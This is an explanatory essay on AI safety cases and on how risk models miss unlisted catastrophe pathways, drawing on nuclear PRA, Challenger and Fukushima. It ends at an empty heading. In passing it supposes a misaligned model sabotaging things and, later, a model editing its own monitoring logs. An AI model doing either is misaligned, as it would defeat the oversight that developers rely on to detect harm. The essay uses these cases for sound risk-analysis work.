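# How safety cases for advanced AI handle unmodelled tail risks

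## Safety cases and the risks they are meant to rule out

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms write safety cases for their regulators, and the Ministry of Defence requires them when it buys equipment. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

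In a safety case, a developer has to explain why its tests and practices together show that the system poses no unacceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats this focus on outcomes as what distinguishes a safety case from a file of test results or a checklist of good practices. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers assume the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Their acceptance applies only within a stated scope, such as access through the developer's own servers for two years, so a developer who later publishes the model for anyone to download needs a new case.

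### What a safety case contains

The top claim is the statement about safety that the whole case supports. It is usually too broad to check directly, so the author splits it into sub-claims, and keeps splitting those until each is narrow enough to check against evidence. Evidence can be a test result, a mathematical proof, an expert's judgement or a record of how a team worked. The argument is the reasoning for why each claim would be true if the sub-claims below it were true.

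Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an example for cyberattacks. Cut down to a single branch and simplified, it runs like this:

- Top claim: releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattack.
- Sub-claim: the model cannot raise a technical novice to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
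- Narrower sub-claim: even with the model's help, novices do worse than apprentices on a set of practice problems about such flaws.
- Evidence: the scores, and records showing that the testers followed good practice.

Each step down depends on an assumption, which the template records as a "side-claim". Moving from real infrastructure to practice problems assumes that the problems resemble real attacks. Moving from cyberattacks in general to a few scenarios like the novice's assumes that the list of scenarios is comprehensive. To defend the list, Goemans and colleagues choose the scenarios that require the least skill, reasoning that a model unable to help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in others. This shortcut is sensible, but it works only if models gain abilities roughly in order of difficulty, because it would miss a model that failed the easy tasks but managed a hard one.

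The template puts attacks unlike any seen before in a separate branch, because developers may be unable to foresee them and write tests for them. This branch relies on evidence that the developer will watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case and respond. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the branch goes from claim to evidence with no argument in between. A reader would want an argument there, because a plan for responding to a new attack does not show that the first one will be small.

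### From reactors to AI models

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year requires every nuclear plant to have a licence, and a standard licence condition obliges the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Other hazardous industries had traditionally relied on design rules to assure safety. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened faith in that approach, since a company could obey every rule without studying its plant as a whole.

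*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces how the method spread. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, prompted a European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers had to report in writing on the potential for major accidents at their sites. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should submit a safety case for each offshore installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). By 2016, when *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues) reviewed British practice, safety cases were also used in railways, civil aviation, defence and car manufacture.

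Writing a safety case can reveal hazards. Wilkinson describes a 1970s oil platform that its operator had modified to take an extra pipeline. While preparing the case, the operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing the problem.

The method has also failed badly. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the manufacturers, that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in it, and that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had never been properly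 resolved. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire-suppression system in the bay where the fire started. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable", provided that people use them to think. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence either way on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) is an early and detailed proposal for AI safety cases. It describes four arguments a developer could make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause one, but claims that monitoring and other restrictions would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would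 behave as intended even if it could do great harm. In a deference argument, people rely on the judgement of other AI systems they have reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in order as models grow more capable.

Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators might use safety cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began sketching safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, but warned that nobody could yet write a full one. Developers have published risk reports since 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter on misalignment, which it presents as an argument in a series of numbered claims. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers did not intend and would reject. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational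 north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Britain, where the method began, has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It lists the absence of safety evidence before release among ten gaps.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases should be called safety cases. AI developers borrowed the method because other industries use it, and engineers in those industries build the case from the first design through to decommissioning. The AI proposals mostly justify a finished model at deployment. OpenAI's position that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run partly answers this criticism.

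### Catastrophe and the 1-in-10,000 claim

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They say an AI system causes a catastrophe if it would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement, whether people misuse the system, the system acts on its own, or both. Buhl and colleagues set a higher threshold of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and also count serious disruption of the social and political order.

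Some papers on safety cases give example thresholds for how improbable a catastrophe must be before a developer may go ahead. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% over the period that the safety case covers, and Buhl and colleagues use 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Goemans and colleagues decline to give a number. They argued in 2024 that nobody could reliably evaluate such thresholds for frontier AI, and that a figure would suggest a rigour that the evidence lacked.

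A number still helps show where the reasoning can go wrong. Suppose a developer claims that deploying its model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. This claim and all the figures behind it are invented. Over one year, the claim is ten times stricter than the example from Clymer and colleagues and a thousand times laxer than the one from Buhl and colleagues.

To arrive at the figure, the developer needs a risk model, which lists the hazards, the pathways from hazard to harm, and the probabilities used in the analysis. (Goemans and colleagues use "risk model" for a single scenario, made up of an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. Here it covers all the scenarios, because the figure is a total.) A pathway is a described sequence of events by which an AI system could lead to serious harm. For example, a group sets out to make a biological weapon, gets substantial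 help from the AI system, and carries out an attack.

The probability of such a sequence depends on conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a group gets substantial help, and a 1 in 20 chance that a group with that help goes on to cause a catastrophe. Then the pathway has a probability of

1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000 per year.

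The 1 in 20 has to be the chance of success for groups that have had the help. Groups in general would succeed less often, so a developer who used their rate would make the pathway look safer than it is.

Suppose the developer also lists an attack on infrastructure, at 3 in 100,000 per year, and sabotage by a misaligned model, at 2 in 100,000. The first pathway's 1 in 20,000 is 5 in 100,000, so the three add up to 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. This sum can be higher than the chance that at least one of them happens, because two might happen in the same year, but it cannot be lower, which is why the claim includes the words "at most".

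These figures already allow for the model's refusals, the monitoring and every other safeguard, so the total is a residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has counted them all. It is also a tail risk, the risk of an outcome that is very unlikely and very harmful. Expected harm combines the two features by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the expected harm is

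1/10,000 × 10,000 deaths = 1 death per year.

A factory that loses one worker a year has the same expected harm, but its owner would soon notice if the true number were ten. If the AI developer's estimate were also ten times too low, the developer would probably see no sign of the error for centuries.

### The missing term

The developer computed the 1 in 10,000 from three listed pathways. Whoever decides on release needs the chance of a catastrophe by any pathway, listed or not:

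chance of catastrophe = chance by a listed pathway + chance by unlisted pathways alone.

The developer has estimated only the first term. Using that estimate as the total risk assumes that the other term, the unmodelled risk, is zero. Unmodelled risk comes from hazards or pathways that the risk model does not contain. An unmodelled risk of 1 in a million per year would hardly matter, but one of 1 in 1,000 would bring the total to 11 in 10,000, of which the modelled pathways would make up one eleventh. More testing of the three modelled pathways would not show which case applies.

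According to Wilkinson, every safety case regime requires operators to demonstrate that they have identified and assessed all the relevant risks, and have reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a case to be "demonstrably complete for its intended purpose" and operators to identify hazards by a thorough and systematic process. An inspector can examine that process without learning whether it found every hazard, and safety cases can easily pass over this gap. Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly about a line that appears in safety cases: "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated". Kelly worried that the line glosses over untidy mitigation, but it also leaves out any hazards that nobody identified.

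The demand is harder to meet for AI than for a reactor, which has a known purpose and a fixed site. Developers release general-purpose models to large numbers of people for open-ended use, and Buhl and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually. Developers therefore have to argue separately that their list of risks is complete. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, a full safety case includes the claim that the developer has identified all major risk domains, which they expect developers to support with outside assessments and standard methods of hazard analysis. Anthropic's misalignment chapter includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of its eight main claims. Evaluators can test a model only against pathways already on the list, so developers need other evidence that the list is complete.

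## What a risk model can leave out

A pathway to harm is unmodelled when the risk model in use assigns it no probability, either on its own or as part of a broader category. The term is relative to a particular model, so a pathway can be unmodelled even if people elsewhere know it well. A pathway that the developer has included but given too low a probability is a different problem.

A risk model can leave out a risk that one of its headings seems to cover. In the running example, the developer estimated the risk of an attack on infrastructure at 3 in 100,000 per year. If the developer added up estimates for attacks on the power grid and attacks on waterworks, then an attack on hospitals is unmodelled. If the developer started instead from how often attacks on infrastructure of any sort succeed, the figure includes attacks on hospitals, although nobody described one. A reviewer has to see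 how the developer reached each number, because the list of risks alone doesn't show this.

### Wrong numbers, wrong structure and missing entries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about a risk model. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) describes them for plant operators.

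Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about a model's inputs, such as how often a pump fails to start. Data on rare failures are scarce, so analysts give each input a probability distribution and calculate the resulting spread in the output. Model uncertainty arises when there are several defensible ways to represent something and experts don't agree on one. For example, they can disagree about how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after losing cooling. Analysts then rerun the calculation under the competing assumptions to see whether the decision would change.

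A risk model is complete if it contains every hazard and pathway that matters for its conclusion. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model lacks. Analysts know about some of these gaps. To save effort, they may have left out fires started by earthquakes. They may also have left out the effects of ageing and poor organisation, because nobody agrees on how to model them. For a known gap, they can often make a deliberately pessimistic estimate and show that even then the missing item would add little risk. They can't make such an estimate for a gap they don't know about. Drouin and colleagues say that no analysis, probabilistic or otherwise, can address unknown ways of failing. They leave these to safety margins, monitoring, and defence in depth, which means several layers of protection in case one fails.

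Readers of a risk estimate can easily miss this division. In answers to common questions about its methods, the NRC gives the example of a plant whose estimated frequency of core damage has a 90% range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year. Even a hundredfold range like this may not cover everything, because analysts usually compute such ranges from the spread of the inputs and, as Drouin and colleagues note, seldom treat the other two kinds of uncertainty so formally. If the developer in the running example reported a range of "between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000", the upper figure would still not include the unlisted pathways.

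Omissions can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Drouin and colleagues mention risk models that give a plant no credit for its main feedwater system, which can help cool the reactor. That kind of omission makes the risk estimate too high, whereas leaving out a route to disaster can only make it too low.

People also confuse missing outcomes with heavy tails. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large values are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, fits the financial losses since 1979 with a Pareto distribution of index 0.55. In the tail of such a distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to

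1/x^0.55.

With an index of 0.55, a loss ten times as large is only about 3.5 times as rare, since 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5. When the index is 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of the recorded losses never stabilises, and one new accident can outweigh all the earlier ones together. The curve does give a probability to losses larger than any on record, but it gives none to the theft of plutonium from a plant. Theft is not an accident and was never in the data, so a better estimate of the index would not bring it into the model.

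The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), using "risk" for cases where people can measure the odds and "uncertainty" for those where they cannot. A heavy tail with a well-estimated index is risk in his sense, however bad the losses.

### Who knew what

Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) popularised the term "black swan" for events that are surprising, have an extreme impact and seem explicable afterwards. The term covers very different kinds of ignorance. In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management* (2015), the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven separates them by who knew what beforehand.

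Sometimes nobody had conceived of the event. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, no chemist suspected that they would damage the ozone layer, and nobody worked out how they could until 1974. In other cases, other people have the relevant knowledge but the analysts do not. A virologist might know of a laboratory shortcut that nobody on an AI developer's safety team has heard of. Aven's remaining group consists of events that the analysts considered but dismissed as too improbable to matter.

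A dismissed hazard is unmodelled if the analysts removed it from the list of hazards, but if they kept it with a tiny probability, they misestimated a parameter. The estimated total risk is nearly the same either way, but a reviewer can challenge a tiny probability much more easily than a deleted entry.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. The safety team could have learned about the laboratory shortcut by asking a virologist, and analysts who dismissed a hazard might decide to include it after reviewing their reasons. Neither step would have revealed the danger to the ozone layer in 1930.

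### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the standard way to quantify the risk of reactor accidents. Analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The NRC traces the general framework to a 1967 proposal by Farmer, who wanted analysts to consider a wide range of accidents instead of sorting them into "credible" and "incredible" ones.

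The analysts draw two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a disturbance, such as a power cut, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one safeguard and works backwards to the faults that could cause it.

Take an invented plant that loses power from the grid once in 20 years on average, a frequency of 0.05 per year. It has two backup generators, either of which is enough, and batteries that last a few hours. The fault tree for "no backup power" has two routes:

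- Both generators fail to start. Each fails 2% of the time, so if the failures are independent the chance is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
- Dirt in the shared fuel tank stops both. Say the chance is 0.0001.

Adding the routes gives 0.0005. Dirty fuel is a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness makes several safeguards fail together. The event tree then needs one more number, the chance that the grid stays down until the batteries are empty, which is 0.1. It has three endings:

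| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup power works | 0.05 × 0.9995 | 0.049975 | Safe |
| Backup power fails, grid returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0005 × 0.9 | 0.0000225 | Safe |
| Backup power fails, grid stays down | 0.05 × 0.0005 × 0.1 | 0.0000025 | Core damage |

The calculated frequency of core damage is 2.5 in a million per year, or once in 400,000 years. The 0.1 is the probability that the grid stays down given that backup power has failed.

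The three frequencies add up to exactly 0.05, which is a sound check on the arithmetic but can give a false sense of completeness. The branches cover every combination of answers to the questions the analyst asked, so the frequencies would still add up if she had forgotten something.

Suppose she forgot floods. Once in 10,000 years, a flood at this site cuts the grid connection, disables both generators and keeps repair crews away until the batteries are empty. The analysis should treat the flood as a disturbance with its own event tree. Including it would add 100 in a million a year to the frequency of core damage, 40 times the total she computed. She could also have left something out of the trees she did build. The event tree might have no branch for the human error of switching off a working pump. If the fault tree had no entry for dirty fuel, it would put the chance of losing backup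 power at only 0.0004.

### The record in reactors and rockets

Low risk estimates can depend heavily on multiplying probabilities, as an early example shows. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year. The company assumed that three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years, and multiplied the three probabilities together (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). This calculation is correct only if no single event can disable more than one subsystem.

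The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, was the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants. It put the frequency of core damage at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The NRC, which had commissioned the study, asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the committee praised the method but could not say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that the study greatly understated its margins of error. The NRC then announced that it no longer considered the study's figures for the overall risk reliable.

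In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Their instruments misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident helped PRA's reputation more than it hurt it, because Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk, while regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The team had got the pathway roughly right, even if its risk estimate was open to question. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of encouraging PRA in all its regulatory work.

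In 2000, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote a letter rebutting a critical report by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The committee accepted that completeness "remains an issue", but thought it unlikely that any major contributor to risk had been missed, since so many different practitioners had by then applied the method. It also listed gaps in current PRAs: many covered only reactors at full power, treated fires less thoroughly than other causes, and did not assess accidents in spent fuel pools.

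On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. According to Raju, the complex had 13 backup diesel generators, and the wave disabled 12 of them. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be

13 × (1/10)^12 × 9/10 ≈ 1 in 100 billion per year.

Raju offers that figure, which nobody relied on, as the naive answer, to show how little redundancy helps against an event that hits every copy at once. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues more generally that a computed core-damage frequency cannot account for dependence between a reactor's protections and the events that test them, and that the assumptions behind that frequency usually bias it downwards.

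In Aven's terms, the tsunami was a hazard that people had considered and set aside. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had already named floods among the unknowns that would continue to affect PRA. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 metres, far above the height the plant was designed for, but its managers put off acting on the result. The *Official Report* (2012) of the Japanese parliament's investigation commission says that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a wave reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The committee's statement in 2000 concerned American PRAs, so Fukushima does not strictly refute it, but the work of many practitioners on the same kind of problem had not protected this plant.

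Spaceflight offers a similar case. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Their answers, which he reported in an appendix to the commission's report (1986), ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one, but it lost two in 135 flights.

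NASA knew before the Challenger accident that hot gas had partly burned through the shuttle's seals on earlier flights. Because the damage had gone only a third of the way through, some officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no burning at all, so any damage was a sign that something was wrong. The managers' figure did not come from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), so Challenger is stronger evidence against confident guessing than against event trees. An event tree that reflected what NASA knew would have needed a branch for the seals.

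### Predicted and observed accidents

Critics of PRA have also compared its results with accident statistics. Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors, including three at Fukushima, in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about 5 per 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC's goal is a PRA estimate below 1 per 10,000 reactor-years. The running example happens to use the same figure, though core damage usually falls far short of a catastrophe.

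Other analysts arrive at different figures. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on how one treats Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer and former NRC commissioner who defends PRA, puts the American figure at one accident in 3,839 reactor-years. The table compares some of these figures with estimates made in advance.

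| Figure | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Raju, observed worldwide | 1 in 1,906 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima as one accident | 1 in 2,541 |
| Rose and Sweeting, observed worldwide | 1 in 3,704 |
| Apostolakis, observed in the US | 1 in 3,839 |
| Reactor Safety Study, estimated in 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Areva's estimate for its EPR design | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Westinghouse's estimate for its AP1000 design | 1 in 2 million |

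The observed rates differ by at most a factor of about two, so the dispute over counting matters little. All are at least five times the 1975 estimate and hundreds of times the estimates for the new designs.

Raju asks how probable it is that the true accident rate is as low as the manufacturers say. He assumes that accidents arrive independently at a constant rate, which gives a Poisson distribution, and starts with no preference among possible rates. If every reactor in history had been as safe as Areva says the EPR is, we would expect about 0.01 core-damage accidents by 2012, but there were eight. He calculates a probability of about 5 in 10^24 that the true rate is at or below Areva's figure.

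Defenders of PRA reject the comparison. Past accidents are a guide to a new reactor only if old and new reactors are "exchangeable", meaning alike for statistical purposes. The NRC says they are not, because risk depends heavily on each plant's details and because operators have made major improvements over the years. Apostolakis lists some improvements that followed accidents, including new regulations after Three Mile Island and after Fukushima.

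Raju anticipated this reply. In a second model he let the accident rate fall exponentially with experience, and the probability for the EPR was still only 3 in 10^16. But he assumed that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50 since the early reactors. An industry that had improved fifty-fold to reach Areva's figure would have started at about 3.5 in 100,000 and should have had about 0.14 accidents in all, so the assumption almost determines the result before the data are considered. Someone who believes that a new design is a thousand times safer than the old ones will not accept that limit, and Raju says that readers may choose another.

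In an independent study, Rose and Sweeting found little or no evidence, depending on the database, that the nuclear industry had learned from past accidents. There have been so few core melts, though, that even substantial learning would be hard to detect.

The NRC also defends PRAs by saying that they do not make predictions. It compares them to the odds for a roll of two dice. A gambler who knows that 7 is the most likely total has useful information, and a roll of 12 does not prove him wrong. That is fair for one roll, but a gambler who sees 12 come up repeatedly should suspect the dice, and the complaint about PRA concerns repeated accidents. The NRC has a stronger argument when it says that PRA helps engineers find improvements. Its advisory committee credited the method with safety rules on station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant.

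The manufacturers' estimates therefore remain unproven, and the historical record is good reason to distrust them. Raju adds a case where exchangeability is hardly in doubt, because the failures occurred on the same aircraft that the estimate covered. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its new 787 would vent smoke once in every 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000 hours.

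None of these comparisons can show how much of the gap comes from missing pathways and how much from wrong numbers or false assumptions of independence. The advisory committee reported that estimates for individual plants had been sometimes above and sometimes below operating experience, as one would expect from ordinary errors in the inputs. Missing accident pathways would better explain errors that all go one way, but so would common-cause failures that the analysts underrated. In the best-documented disasters, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Challenger, someone had known of the danger beforehand. The history of PRA is strong evidence that organisations neglect known hazards, but much weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of.

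### Adapting the method to AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that classical PRA assumes analysts can largely specify in advance how a system might fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why that is harder for AI. Engineers can split a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

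Wisakanto and colleagues sample hazards systematically instead of trying to list them all. They use a taxonomy with four main categories to guide the sampling: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of risky fields such as biology, its affordances (the access and tools through which it acts), and the parts of society or nature that it could harm. Assessors imagine each entry at its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed. They look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people do not want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. They can also consider pairs of entries, because a capability that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with access to a particular system.

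Assessors next trace the pathways between capabilities and harms in both directions. Working forwards, an assessor might go from an AI's reasoning skill to a software flaw, then to an infrastructure failure and social harm. Working backwards, she starts from the harm and asks what would have to be true for it to happen. A pathway that turns up only when she works backwards shows that the forward search was incomplete. Agreement between the two searches is weaker evidence that they were complete, since she may have the same blind spot in both directions.

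Assessors then give each scenario a severity on a six-step scale and a likelihood in one of nine broad bands that differ by orders of magnitude. They calculate the likelihood by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps, as in an event tree. They must record their assumptions, and if team members still disagree after discussion, they use the highest estimate.

The final report card shows the highest risk level found in each area. This keeps the worst scenario visible but does not show the total risk. A hundred separate pathways at 1 in a million each add up to 1 in 10,000, yet the report card would look much the same with one such pathway as with a hundred. To support the 1-in-10,000 claim, a developer would have to add up the scenarios separately, and the total would still omit any that the assessors did not think of.

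Wisakanto and colleagues write that their method, like all current ones, cannot "completely address unknown unknowns". They recommend leaving an ample buffer for these but give no rule for its size. There is also no general rule for when to stop sampling, so assessors explain in writing why they think they have sampled enough. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that assessors may anchor on the categories they are given, which is a danger with any taxonomy.

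The method is better than brainstorming a few scenarios because a reviewer can see which entries the assessors examined. It is not yet clear whether it finds more of the hazards that matter. The paper reports favourable comments from risk experts and describes a spreadsheet tool in early user testing, but it leaves studies of hazard coverage to future work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the method as one of a few attempts to apply established hazard analysis to frontier AI, where such analysis still has limited use.

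### Can "something else" have a probability?

A developer could try to close the gap by adding "catastrophe by any other pathway" to the end of its list, which would make the list complete by definition. Philosophers call such an entry a catch-all hypothesis, and any probability left over from the other entries belongs to it. The difficulty is deciding how much probability to assign to it.

Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all in his essay *Scientific Inference* (1970). The essay defends a form of Bayesianism, the view that rational people hold degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and revise them as evidence comes in. Scientists rarely have grounds to think that the true theory is among those already proposed, so a reasonable person reserves some belief for the catch-all. Giving it a probability of zero would be dogmatic, and by the rules of probability no later evidence could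 raise that probability.

Revising the reserve is the hard part, because a Bayesian updating a hypothesis needs to know how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has some unlisted way of causing a catastrophe, and a month of testing turns up nothing. If such a flaw would show up in testing half the time, the probability falls to about 1 in 2,000. If it would never show up, the probability stays at 1 in 1,000. The developer can't tell which is right from the words "some unlisted way". Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), called the problem intractable, because solving it for scientific theories would mean predicting the future of science.

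Salmon avoided the problem by comparing only the theories on the list, so that the catch-all cancels out. This works for a scientist choosing between two rival theories, but it doesn't help with a top claim about total risk. The developer's figures imply that a catastrophe through biological weapons is 2.5 times as likely as one through sabotage by the model, and that ratio could be correct even if an unlisted pathway were more dangerous than either.

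History gives some reason to take the catch-all seriously. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that their evidence supported just as well and that later scientists came to accept. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position. One objection is that modern science has far more people searching for alternatives. Stanford has replied that peer review and competition for grants also make researchers more cautious about what they explore. His argument concerns fundamental theories about things nobody can observe directly, and it does not yield a rate at which engineers miss hazards. Even if he is right, a developer can conclude little more than that the catch-all should not be zero.

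Economists have studied how beliefs should change when a person becomes aware of a new possibility. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the new possibility should take probability from all the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios between the old ones stay the same. Suppose the developer discovers a fourth pathway and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. The probability of every old possibility, including "no catastrophe", then falls by a thousandth of its value, and the three listed pathways keep their ratio of 5 to 3 to 2. The rule does not determine what probability the new pathway should get.

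Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), argue that the rule is wrong in general, because a discovery can also change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. Suppose the developer learns that the model could edit its own monitoring logs. This new possibility undermines the clean logs that had made sabotage look improbable. The probability of sabotage should now rise relative to that of biological weapons, because the evidence about weapons never depended on the logs. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, a developer who finds an omitted risk must not only add it to the total but also recheck every estimate that depended on having overlooked it.

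Karni and Vierø's later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), shows that a consistent theory of choice can include a degree of belief that one will meet something one cannot now describe. A person can therefore act on a probability for the catch-all without contradicting herself, but almost any number would meet that low standard.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that better grounds might come from experience, because people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. A traveller in an unfamiliar country expects more surprises than a cook following a familiar recipe, though neither can say what they will be. A developer can similarly record how often its reviews find a pathway missing from all earlier lists, and use statistical methods to estimate unseen types of failure from those counts. If each of the last four reviews added a pathway, the developer should expect the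 fifth to add one too. It is much harder to infer how deadly the new pathway would be, and the 1-in-10,000 claim also depends on that.

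## The chance that the safety argument is itself wrong

An unlisted pathway is only one of the faults that can make a risk estimate wrong. The analyst may also have relied on a false theory, treated linked failures as independent, or made an arithmetic error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposed allowing for all such faults at once by asking how likely it is that the argument behind the estimate is wrong.

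They start from the fact that experts reach a risk estimate through an argument, so the number holds only if the argument is sound. Experts are fallible, so there is some chance that it isn't. A person deciding whether to go ahead needs the probability of catastrophe in either case. Write X for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". The experts have supplied P(X|A), the probability of X given A. The decision-maker needs P(X), and the rules of probability connect the two:

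P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The experts' estimate leaves out the second product. The experts could allow for a mistake in one step by offering an alternative to that step, but to allow for the failure of the whole argument they would need another argument, which could also fail.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues imagine a reader who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's overall estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would have made almost no difference. An argument that a catastrophe is impossible needs the same correction, because it shows only that the chance is zero if the argument is sound.

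In the running example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance per year of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.0005 = 0.000595,

or about 6 in 10,000, and 84% of it comes from the possible flaw. Even if the developer eliminated the three listed pathways entirely, the total would still be 5 in 10,000. To defend the original claim, the developer could halve the listed risk to 1 in 20,000 and cut the chance of a flaw to 0.5%, which would bring the total to just under 1 in 10,000.

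### Theory, model and calculation

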